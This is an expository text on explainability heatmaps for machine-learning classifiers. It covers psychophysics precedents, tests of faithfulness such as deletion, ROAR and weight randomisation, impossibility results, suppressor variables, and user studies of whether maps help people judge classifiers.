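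Gradients stop being useful when the forecast extends too far ahead. Suppose a small disturbance doubles every six hours. After ten days the gradient is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, which implies that a change of 0.01 degrees would alter the forecast by ten billion degrees. The gradient is correct only for infinitely small changes, and any real change is too large for it. Errico put the limit at up to three days for large weather systems without rain, and often much less when rain matters.

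Switches are the other main problem. If a simulator produces rain only above a certain moisture level, the gradient of rainfall is zero just below that level, just as a decision tree's gradient is zero between its thresholds. Some modellers replace the switch with a smooth curve to get a useful gradient, but the curve must not distort the physics.

### Human observers

Psychologists were making similar maps of people decades before anyone made them for neural networks. In 1971, Albert Ahumada and John Lovell asked listeners to detect a tone in noise and analysed which features of the noise affected the answers. Vision researchers later developed the idea into the classification image. *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* describes the usual calculation:

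C_i = (average noise at i when the answer was "yes") − (average noise at i when the answer was "no")

If extra energy at some frequency makes people more likely to report a tone, "yes" trials will contain more noise there on average. The difference is then positive at that frequency and close to zero at frequencies that people ignore.

Classification images, like Shapley values, can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose the noise at each of two points is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a listener answers "yes" only when the two differ. The "yes" trials are then (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and the "no" trials are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). The noise at each point averages zero in both sets of trials, so the classification image is blank.

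People also answer slowly and inconsistently, so the images need many trials. Suppose a point in the noise changes the chance of a "yes" from 48% to 52%. The expected difference is 0.08, while the standard error is 0.063 after 1,000 trials and 0.02 after 10,000. In an image with 1,000 irrelevant points, about 45 would differ from zero by more than two standard errors by chance. *A Psychophysical Imaging Method Evidencing Auditory Cue Extraction during Speech Perception*, which asks listeners to tell "aba" from "ada" in noise, therefore fits a statistical model that favours smooth maps.

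In 2001, Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns introduced Bubbles, which hides most of a picture behind a mask with small, soft-edged holes in random places. Averaging the masks separately for correct and incorrect answers shows which areas help people answer correctly. RISE later used much the same method on image classifiers.

*Abnormal visual representations associated with confusion of perceived facial expression in schizophrenia* used Bubbles with 40 photographs of faces showing joy, fear, anger or no emotion. Each participant completed 1,000 trials. The program kept accuracy at 75% by adjusting the number of holes through which the face was visible, so the number of holes also measured how much of a face the person needed to see. The resulting map describes how someone recognises expressions across many faces, whereas an input heatmap explains one answer to one picture.

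Researchers can also record observers' brain activity instead of their answers. *Potentiated early neural responses to fearful faces* describes a version of Bubbles that uses 500 to 2,000 images. The study found that the stronger early response to fearful faces didn't come from specific parts of the face. This leaves open whether the brain responds to something spread across the whole face or to a combination of parts.

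### When a map is informative

A map is most useful when the system meets four conditions. First, each part of the input needs to mean something separately, as a temperature over the Atlantic does. A single digit of a table address doesn't meet this condition, because neighbouring addresses can hold unrelated values.

The reference also has to be meaningful. Errico could compare the storm with a slightly different atmosphere that fit the measurements equally well, but a card number has no such neutral alternative, because 0 is a digit like any other.

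The effects of the parts should mostly add up. To check this, one can fit an additive formula to the scores of randomly altered inputs, as LIME does, and calculate the share of the variation in scores that it explains. If all four combinations of two binary inputs are equally likely, the formula explains all the variation for a simple sum, two thirds for AND and OR, and none for exclusive-or. When the share is close to zero, a map with one number per part leaves out nearly everything that determines the output.

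Finally, a heatmap requires enough queries to separate real effects from noise. A short program can answer millions in a minute, while a person may need several sessions to answer a thousand. A weather simulation is too slow for masking every grid point separately, so a detailed map is practical only with the adjoint model.

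## Testing whether a map is faithful

A faithful map reflects what the system does, whether or not it looks sensible to a person. Nobody knows the correct map of a trained network in advance, so most tests check something that should be true if the map is correct.

### Deletion and insertion

The usual first test is deletion, which several of the comparisons in earlier sections used:

1. Rank the parts from the highest attribution to the lowest.
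2. Remove them in that order, a few at a time, and record the score after each step.
3. Do the same in random order.
4. Compare the areas under the two curves. A good map gives the smaller area, because the score falls sooner.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.95, and we remove 30% of the pixels in three equal steps:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
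| In the map's order | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| In random order | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

The area is the average height of the curve, with the first and last scores counting half: (0.475 + 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.44. A method fails if its areas, averaged over many inputs, are no smaller than those for random orders.

Insertion adds the parts to a blank or blurred input instead, so a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed both scores as an alternative to comparing maps with boxes that people draw around objects, because such boxes can't show what a network used.

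Insertion and deletion scores detect different mistakes. Suppose inputs a, b and c all equal 1, with a reference of 0, and a map ranks them a, c, b, wrongly placing the irrelevant c above b. If the classifier's output is a OR b, insertion reaches the full output as soon as it adds a, so the mistake doesn't affect the insertion score. Deletion needs all three steps to bring the output to 0, instead of the two it would need if b were ranked above c. If the output is a AND b, the mistake affects the insertion score but not the deletion score.

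*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. It recommends deletion because the first steps stay close to the real photograph, whereas insertion starts from a black image. However, the method it introduces does best on deletion.

### Damaged inputs

Like the masking methods, deletion gives a classifier unfamiliar inputs, so the score may fall just because the picture looks strange. To measure this effect, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore contained most of the information needed to classify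 the photographs, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the inputs were unfamiliar.

Their remedy is ROAR, short for remove and retrain:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the pixels with the highest attributions, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
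4. Repeat this for several percentages, and compare the results with removing random pixels.

A method fails if accuracy falls no faster than when pixels are removed at random. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all failed, and did no better than a simple edge detector that never uses the network. SmoothGrad didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random. Part of the failure may come from how the study ranked pixels. Squaring the attributions, which moves strongly negative pixels to the top of the ranking, was enough to make the three basic methods slightly better than random.

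ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered data sets and trained five networks on each. ROAR also tests these new networks instead of the one that the maps explain.

Hooker and colleagues use a synthetic example to support retraining. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried a signal about the label, and removed the other 12 first, as the worst possible map would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the map were good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until the informative features began to disappear.

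But all 16 features also contained the same random noise, and a linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" features to estimate that noise and subtract it. If one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, subtracting the second from the first gives the exact signal, and a model that does this depends on both. A map is supposed to describe how one particular model responds. Deletion without retraining measures that response, while ROAR measures how much information about the label is left in the data.

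The removed area can also reveal the correct class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that classifies pictures by whether an object is on the left or right. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a blank patch on the same side. A retrained network can use the patch to classify the picture, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR scores the good map poorly.

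Rong and colleagues propose ROAD, short for remove and debias, which fills the removed area with noisy values so that its shape is hard to detect. ROAD doesn't retrain the network, so it needs up to 99% less computation than tests that do. It also ranks methods more consistently, whether the most or least relevant pixels are removed first.

A map's appearance affects its score on both tests. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished maps without using the network or the data. Such processing can't add information about the network, yet it often improved the ROAR score. On three image collections, blurrier maps tended to score better, and ROAD showed the same pattern, probably because a network can recover a few scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but not a large missing patch. This may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared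 and VarGrad, whose maps tend to cause whole objects to be removed.

### A case study with breast scans

How a test removes parts of the input can determine whether it can tell good maps from bad ones. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) explained a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 1,022 scans, holding out 116 for testing, and removed image patches in steps of 5%.

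They compared four ways of removing a patch. Three overwrote it with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright value or the lowest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the patch out of the transformer's attention calculations. These are the average deletion areas for four of the methods, all of which use gradients:

| Order of removal | Dark | Lowest value | Bright | Attention masking |
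|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With dark patches (the first column), every method is about as good as random removal, though HiResCAM looks slightly worse. With attention masking, all four clearly beat random removal. Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the order of the top two methods changes from column to column, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The dark-patch result is a more important warning, because someone who ran only that test would conclude that none of the maps worked.

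They also found that Grad-CAM's lead comes partly from making maps specific to the class being explained. Plain attention weights give one map for all classes, so for a fairer comparison they averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, compared with 0.407 for the last layer's attention weights.

The study covers one task and one network, whose accuracy was only 57%. The test is still valid, since a map should be faithful even to a poor classifier, but the methods may rank differently on a more accurate one.

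### Using only changes that the model knows

Filling the gaps in damaged inputs with better values makes the inputs more like the training data, but it is hard to know when they are similar enough. The 2025 evaluation of distance-based classifiers, for instance, used values that fitted the remaining features. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose a stricter rule called validity, under which a test may use only changes that the model was trained to handle. They combine it with agreement, which requires the attributions to predict the effect of each change to within a stated tolerance.

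Their example is their own language model, Steerling-8B. During training, it reconstructed texts in which a mask symbol had replaced anywhere from none to all of the words. Because the model was trained on masked words, the fall in the score when a word is masked is not just an effect of unusual input.

The rule is sensible, but most existing models don't meet it. Training a finished model further on masked inputs would help, though the map would then describe the new model. Validity also doesn't determine which combinations of changes to test. For the OR function, the map (0, 0) correctly predicts the effect of masking either input alone, but not of masking both. Madsen and colleagues belong to Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, so an independent evaluation of its attributions would be more convincing than their own.

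### Randomising the network

A map can do well on deletion without depending on the network at all. An edge detector marks the outlines of objects, and removing those will often lower a classifier's score. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests for this problem:

- Replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compare the map with the original after each step.
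- Train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compare the two networks' maps.

If the map hardly changes when the network's weights are randomized, the method fails, because it can't explain what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from both failed methods stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and resembled the output of an edge detector.

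After randomisation, the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of the object, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. For example, suppose the input is (0, 0, 4, 2), the trained network's gradient is (3, 1, 2, −1) and the random network's is (−1, 2, −2, 2). Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 8, −2) for the trained network and (0, 0, −8, 4) for the random one. The signs are reversed, but a map that shows only the size of the attributions ranks the parts in the same order both times. The zeros come from the input, so they stay zero whatever the weights are.

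*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirms that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map. It also finds that conclusions from images don't transfer directly to text, so a method's result on photographs is not a good basis for deciding whether to use it on sentences.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticised the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They noticed that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did badly on it but clearly beat three gradient methods when the researchers blurred parts of the image and measured the effect. Several of the researchers helped to invent LRP, so they had a reason to doubt the test, but others can check their arguments.

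Their first argument is that noise helps a method pass. The test usually compares maps using a similarity measure that depends on how they vary together, and two unrelated random maps don't vary together. A method that drew a new random map every time would therefore get an almost perfect result. This is a decisive objection to ranking methods by how much their maps change.

The second argument is that randomising a network's upper layers leaves its lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, whatever their weights. A faithful map should then leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of one such network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original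 scores, so its maps should have stayed similar too.

This second argument doesn't work for guided backpropagation, whose maps changed little even when every layer was randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers a better defence. In a photograph with one main object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the weights. The paper therefore repeated the test on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed.

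### Known answers

Those pictures also allow a more direct test, because we know what a faithful map should mark. One network learned to name a digit in the picture, and another learned to name a shape beside it. The maps marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

To run such a test:

1. Add a feature that determines the label to the training data, such as a small square in every picture of one class.
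2. Train the system, then add and remove the feature in test images to confirm that the system uses it.
3. Compute maps and measure how much of the attribution falls on the feature.
4. Repeat this with a system trained without the feature.

A map can fail by missing a feature that the system uses or by marking one that the system ignores, as happened with some of the hospital tags in "Finding shortcuts in image classifiers". A test must therefore check which features the system uses, because it may not predict the label in the expected way. Audio benchmarks with known event times don't establish whether the system uses those events.

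We can test a heatmap method on a function written by hand, because we then know how the output depends on each input. For example, s = 2a − 3b + 1 doesn't depend on a third input, c. If the method replaces removed inputs with values from a single fixed reference, rather than values chosen based on the remaining inputs, any nonzero attribution to c is a mistake in the method or its code.

Both kinds of test are limited because their answers are easier to find than those in real problems. A method that finds a square in the corner may still miss a texture, and one that works on a three-input formula may fail on a deep network, so failing these tests is more informative than passing them.

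### Repeat runs, small changes and other methods

If a method uses random samples, running it with different seeds shows how much of the map is due to chance ("Computing a map by masking the input" explains how to read the spread). A related test is to change the input slightly, such as by brightening a photograph a little, and keep only the copies whose score hardly changes. If the parts marked as most important differ from copy to copy, a reader shouldn't rely on fine detail in any one map.

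If a network's gradients are unstable, a faithful gradient map has to be unstable too, so instability doesn't always mean the method is flawed. An edge detector, by contrast, is very stable but explains nothing about the network. Sarpong and Commey also warn that someone can alter a map almost at will while barely changing the prediction.

A map often differs from those produced by other methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For example, if one map ranks four parts A, B, C, D and another ranks them C, A, B, D, the correlation is 0.4. The two maps differ on which part matters most, though both rank D last.

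Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because gradients, contributions and the effects of removal measure different things. The impossibility theorem in "What a reader can infer from a map" is another reason to expect differences. Two methods should agree only if they explain the same score, use the same reference and measure the same thing. If they still differ, one possible cause is that they divide the effects of interactions between parts of the input differently.

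### When the tests disagree

One might hope to settle such disputes with a faithfulness test, but the tests can also disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, demonstrate this with a score that depends on four inputs. All four inputs are 1, the reference is 0 and the score is 20. Removing one input lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which it is. They evaluate three maps by three criteria:

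- Infidelity is the average squared error when the attributions serve as predictions of the effect of removing each input. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall in the score when only the two highest-ranked inputs remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when those two inputs are removed. Higher is better.

| Map | Two highest-ranked inputs | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
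|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map is best by one criterion. This happens because the inputs interact. Removing the third input alone lowers the score by 2 and removing the fourth alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. If the effects added up, the map of the true effects would be best by all three criteria. The example proves that such reversals are possible, but because it is artificial, it doesn't show how common they are.

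Shanklin and colleagues describe eight published criteria in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the score counts in the map's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that each criterion tests a different claim about the system, rather than measuring the same quantity with different amounts of error. Calling a map "faithful" doesn't specify which claim it makes, so the map's purpose has to determine that.

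They apply the idea to the notices in which American lenders must give people the principal reasons for refusing them credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed choosing the reasons with the highest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The short history and heavy use have Shapley values of 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender's record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

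Removing one factor at a time would fix this case, but it would miss both factors when either one alone is enough to trigger a penalty. A better score on a general benchmark can't justify a lender's choice of method. Shanklin and colleagues are right that the lender has to justify it by the purpose of the notice, though they don't offer a rule that works for both cases.

### A minimum set of checks

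There is no agreed standard, but the evidence above supports these checks for any map that someone intends to act on:

1. Run deletion and insertion on many inputs with at least two kinds of filling. Compare the results with random orders and with a simple detector that ignores the system, such as one for edges or loudness.
2. Randomise all the weights and compare the signed maps. If the weights are inaccessible, apply the method to a function that always returns the same number. Every part should then get the same attribution.
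3. Test the method on a case with a known answer, using the same kind of input and the same settings.
4. Repeat the calculation with different random seeds and on slightly altered copies of the input.
5. Compute a second map with a different method, but with the same score and reference.

If the map of a constant function isn't flat, or a method gives credit to an input that a handwritten function never reads, the fault must be in the method, its settings or its code. A poor deletion result may instead come from the values that replaced the deleted inputs, so it is worth trying other values before rejecting the method. If two methods disagree about a region that matters for the decision, editing that region and measuring the score is more useful than computing a third map.

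## What a reader can infer from a map

A reader can draw wrong conclusions even from a correctly computed map. They may assume that changing a bright part would change the system's answer, that the part is related to the class in the real world, or that the system recognised the same thing they see there. People also show maps to decision-makers in the hope of improving their decisions.

### Predicting how the system would respond

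Single-part masking and gradients each measure the effect of a particular change to the input. Such effects are harder to predict from Integrated Gradients or SHAP. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some questions about a system's behaviour, these methods can do no better than guessing.

A single input is enough to see why. Suppose two systems each read one number x, which is 2 for the case at hand, and the reference is 0:

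| x | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A: x | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| System B: the smaller of 2x and 6 − 2x | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.6 |

Systems A and B both score 2 higher at the input than at the reference, so completeness requires an attribution of 2 in both cases, and the maps are identical. But a slightly higher x would raise A's score and lower B's. If x is a loan applicant's savings, the applicant would need opposite advice under the two systems.

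To state the theorem, suppose a reader uses some rule to turn a map into a "yes" or "no" answer to the question "Would a slightly higher x raise the score?" The rule's sensitivity is how often it answers "yes" when that is correct, and its specificity is how often it answers "no" when that is correct. Someone who ignores the map and says "yes" 70% of the time at random has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%. According to the theorem, every rule obeys

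specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both figures are for the worst case among the systems that the reader considers possible. A rule that guarantees a sensitivity of 90% therefore cannot guarantee a specificity above 10%, and saying "yes" at random 90% of the time would do as well.

One of the theorem's two assumptions is that the method is complete and linear. Linearity means that if a score is a sum of separate functions, its map is the sum of their maps. Linearity matters when there are several inputs, because completeness alone fixes only the total of the attributions. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In the example, they give the correct values, 1 for system A and −2 for system B.

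The other assumption is that the possible systems include some like B, whose score bends close to the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition. If the reader knew that the system was linear, they could infer from an attribution of 2 over a distance of 2 that the slope is 1 everywhere, including close to the input.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what a reader can conclude from their maps. Surveys sometimes describe this result too broadly. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. The theorem does give a reason to expect a gradient map to differ from a complete one, since a reader can use a gradient map to answer a question that a complete map can't settle. It concerns the worst case, so it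 doesn't imply that complete maps are useless for every network or question.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the system. To find out whether raising x by 0.2 would raise the score, a reader can run both systems at 2.2. Questions about many parts changing together need more queries. A question about ten pixels needs about 20,000, which would take a little over three minutes at 100 per second.

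This is good advice, but someone still has to choose which of thousands of pixels to ask about. A map can suggest candidates, as it did with the copyright tag in the horse photographs.

### Inputs that carry no information about the class

A part of the input can have a large attribution without being associated with the class, although readers also tend to assume that it is. There can be good reasons for a classifier to use such a part.

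Suppose one microphone beside a machine picks up a signal from the machine, which is 1 if the machine is faulty and −1 if it is healthy, plus traffic noise. A second microphone on the street picks up only the traffic. Call the recordings a = signal + noise and b = noise. The score a − b removes the noise and recovers the signal exactly. If the noise is 1 or −1 with equal probability, there are four equally likely cases, shown here with contributions relative to (0, 0):

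| Machine | Noise | a | b | Score | Contributions of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | (2, −1) |
| Faulty | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Healthy | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | (0, −1) |
| Healthy | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | (−2, 1) |

The street microphone alone is useless for diagnosis, because b is 1 just as often for faulty machines as for healthy ones. The microphone beside the machine alone allows 75% accuracy, because a value of 0 is ambiguous. With both, accuracy is 100%. Statisticians call an input like b a suppressor variable. Here b always receives an attribution, and in the second and third cases it receives all of the attribution.

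Filling in missing values conditionally doesn't fully solve the problem. If the reference is the average over all four cases, the Shapley values are (1, 0) in the first case, where a alone identifies the fault. In the third case they are (−½, −½), because a is ambiguous until b is known.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a similar problem with normally distributed noise. Plain gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both marginal and conditional SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero attribution. So does a deletion test, which means that these maps would pass a standard check of faithfulness. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input. For example, if the street microphone recorded the traffic at a third of its volume, the correct score would be a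 − 3b, and the gradient for b would be three times as large as the gradient for a.

A few of the methods they studied gave the suppressor a value of exactly zero. The simplest computes the covariance between each input and the score, which measures how much the two vary together. In the microphone example, the covariance is 1 for a and 0 for b. But covariance is computed over a whole data set, so it is the same for every recording and cannot explain an individual decision.

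Whether an attribution for b is a mistake depends on what the map is for. The 2021 paper *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* defines an important input as one that is statistically dependent on the target. By that definition, any attribution for b is wrong. Someone who wants to understand the classifier would disagree, because unplugging the street microphone would ruin its diagnoses. The map correctly shows that the classifier relies on b, but a reader who wants to know where faults show up should not use it, because b is statistically independent of the faults.

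*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that advice based on such a model may be to change a suppressor, which would not affect the real outcome. In the example, quieter traffic would not repair the machine. A model may also use an attribute only to remove its influence from other inputs. If the normal level of a substance in the blood rises with age, a classifier may need a patient's age to interpret the measured level, even if age itself is unrelated to the disease.

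A part with a low attribution may still be related to the class if it duplicates another input, as with genes that always vary together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a title similar to that of the earlier theorem, shows that when inputs are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. A ranking of all the inputs therefore cannot both match each model and stay the same from one model to the next.

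### How much does association matter in practice?

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps of image classifiers respond at all to an association between a feature and a class. They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. Depending on the network, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. They made maps of test photographs with and without the watermark, using Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and deconvolution, an older method.

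For all three kinds of network, the watermark area received about twice the image's average attribution when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Depending on the method, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's attribution. Whether the training data linked the watermark to dogs explained only 2% to 3%.

The networks had learned very different things. When the watermark no longer indicated the class, the AUC of the network trained on the 80/20 split fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The network that had never seen a watermark fell only from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test photographs had one, yet its maps gave the watermark more attribution than the other network's maps did.

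Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour encoding, so that black was 1 and white was 0. The pictures looked the same, but the bright watermark now had low values. With the SHAP variant and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the attribution of its area instead of raising it, as one would expect from methods that multiply by the input value.

They conclude that the attributions depend mainly on how striking a feature is, largely regardless of the model. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the study took absolute values, used default settings and didn't include masking. But the study still weakens the usual reading of the horse example, because the tag would have looked about as bright in the map if it had been equally common in every class.

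### Location and property

As with the highlighted sheep in "Finding shortcuts in image classifiers", a map that marks a stop sign doesn't show whether the classifier used the red colour, the eight-sided outline or the letters. Changing one feature at a time can show which ones matter. Suppose the stop-sign score is 9 for the original photograph, 8.5 with a blue sign, 8.8 with a round one and 2 with the letters blanked out. The classifier then depends mainly on the letters, although the map of the original photograph might mark the whole sign.

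One might try to solve this by making the property a separate part of the input. Clark and colleagues tried this with lightness. They darkened half of the animal pictures in a collection and brightened half of the vehicle pictures, then described every pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. A network trained on these pictures had an AUC of 0.97 on similar ones but only 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class, so it relied on lightness.

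The maps didn't reveal whether the network had learned to use lightness. Either way, every method except deconvolution gave the lightness values a larger share of the attribution in bright pictures than in dark ones. Giving a property its own part of the input is therefore not enough if the method mainly responds to large values.

Networks' similarity scores also differ from people's judgments. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied classifiers that explain a decision by matching regions of a photograph to patches from training images. Participants rated how similar the matched pairs looked, and their ratings often differed from the classifiers' scores. An explanation that shows what a region supposedly resembles can therefore still mislead a reader about what the classifier detected there.

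Familiar-looking maps are especially risky for experts. Wilming and colleagues describe a pathologist who looks for known patterns in a map of a tissue image and ignores the unfamiliar ones. The map would then strengthen the pathologist's existing beliefs, whether or not the classifier uses the known patterns.

### Whether maps help people

Controlled studies have tested whether maps help people judge a system's answers and whether they help people predict what it will do.

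Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 members of the public to decide whether a classifier's label for a photograph was correct. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from a masking method called extremal perturbation, or three similar training images. A control group saw a map from a program that marks eye-catching objects and has no access to the classifier. A third of the photographs contained small changes designed to fool the classifier. The table shows how often people judged the label correctly:

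| Shown in addition to the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation and the similar images made people significantly worse.

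The results for unaltered ImageNet photographs are more favourable. Nguyen and colleagues weighted them by how often easy and hard cases occur in practice. Automatically accepting labels above a confidence threshold was then 80.79% accurate. People who saw the classifier's confidence were 84.79% accurate, and those who also saw a map were up to 88.77% accurate. The gain of up to about four points from adding a map is useful, but the map that ignored the classifier helped about as much as Grad-CAM, so the maps may have helped by drawing attention to the object rather than by explaining the decision. On dog breeds, people did worse than the automatic rule whether or not they saw maps.

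In a study by Kim and colleagues with nearly 1,000 participants, people found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for one photograph, each with an explanation but no class name, and had to pick the correct one. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

These results count less against the maps than they seem to. A faithful map of a wrong prediction shows the evidence that led the classifier to the wrong class, and that evidence may look reasonable. The map doesn't contain the correct answer, so it is unsurprising that people struggle to find it there. The main danger is that people trust a prediction more because it comes with an explanation.

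Predicting the classifier is a fairer test. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people for three such tasks. Participants studied a few photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a map. They then had to predict its answers for new photographs without seeing any maps, so they could succeed only by learning a general rule. Each group had about 30 people. These are the accuracies after the third and last round of training:

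| Shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

The husky-or-wolf classifier used the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Grad-CAM maps raised participants' accuracy on this task by 21 points, while maps made without using the classifier didn't help. This is strong evidence that people can learn something true about a classifier from a map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which retells the study, reports that this experiment had 242 participants.

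The gain was modest for leaves, which most people can't classify themselves, and there was no consistent gain for the ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong. The distinction between location and property probably explains much of this. People can predict the husky classifier once they know that it relies on the background, but to predict the leaf classifier they also need to know which feature of the leaf matters. Colin and colleagues report that the difficulty of identifying this feature was a better predictor of where maps would fail than standard faithfulness scores were.

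If so, maps should work better alongside explanations that name properties. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) compared experts given explanations that named concepts with experts also given heatmaps. Accuracy was 75% without the heatmaps and 81.7% with them. The difference is encouraging, but it could easily be due to chance (one-tailed p = 0.09).

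The user study of audible maps for spoken digits suggests that other forms of presentation can also help. But a study needs a comparison group that sees maps unrelated to the system. Without one, researchers can't tell whether people benefited from learning about the system or just from having something to look at.

### Which experiment answers which question

| Question | Can a map answer it? | Experiment |
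|---|---|---|
| Would a very small change to this part raise the score? | Yes, if it is a gradient map | Change the part slightly and run the system again |
| Would replacing this part change the answer? | Only if the map came from masking that part alone with the same replacement, and records the predicted class | Make the replacement and compare the answers |
| Does the system need two parts together, or is either enough? | No, not with one number per part | Mask each part separately, then both |
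| Is this part associated with the class? | No | Compare the part across classes in labelled data, without using the system |
| Would changing this part change the real outcome? | No | Change it in the world, ideally in a randomised trial |
| Which property of this region matters? | No | Edit colour, shape and texture one at a time |
| Is the system's answer correct? | No | Check it against an independent source |
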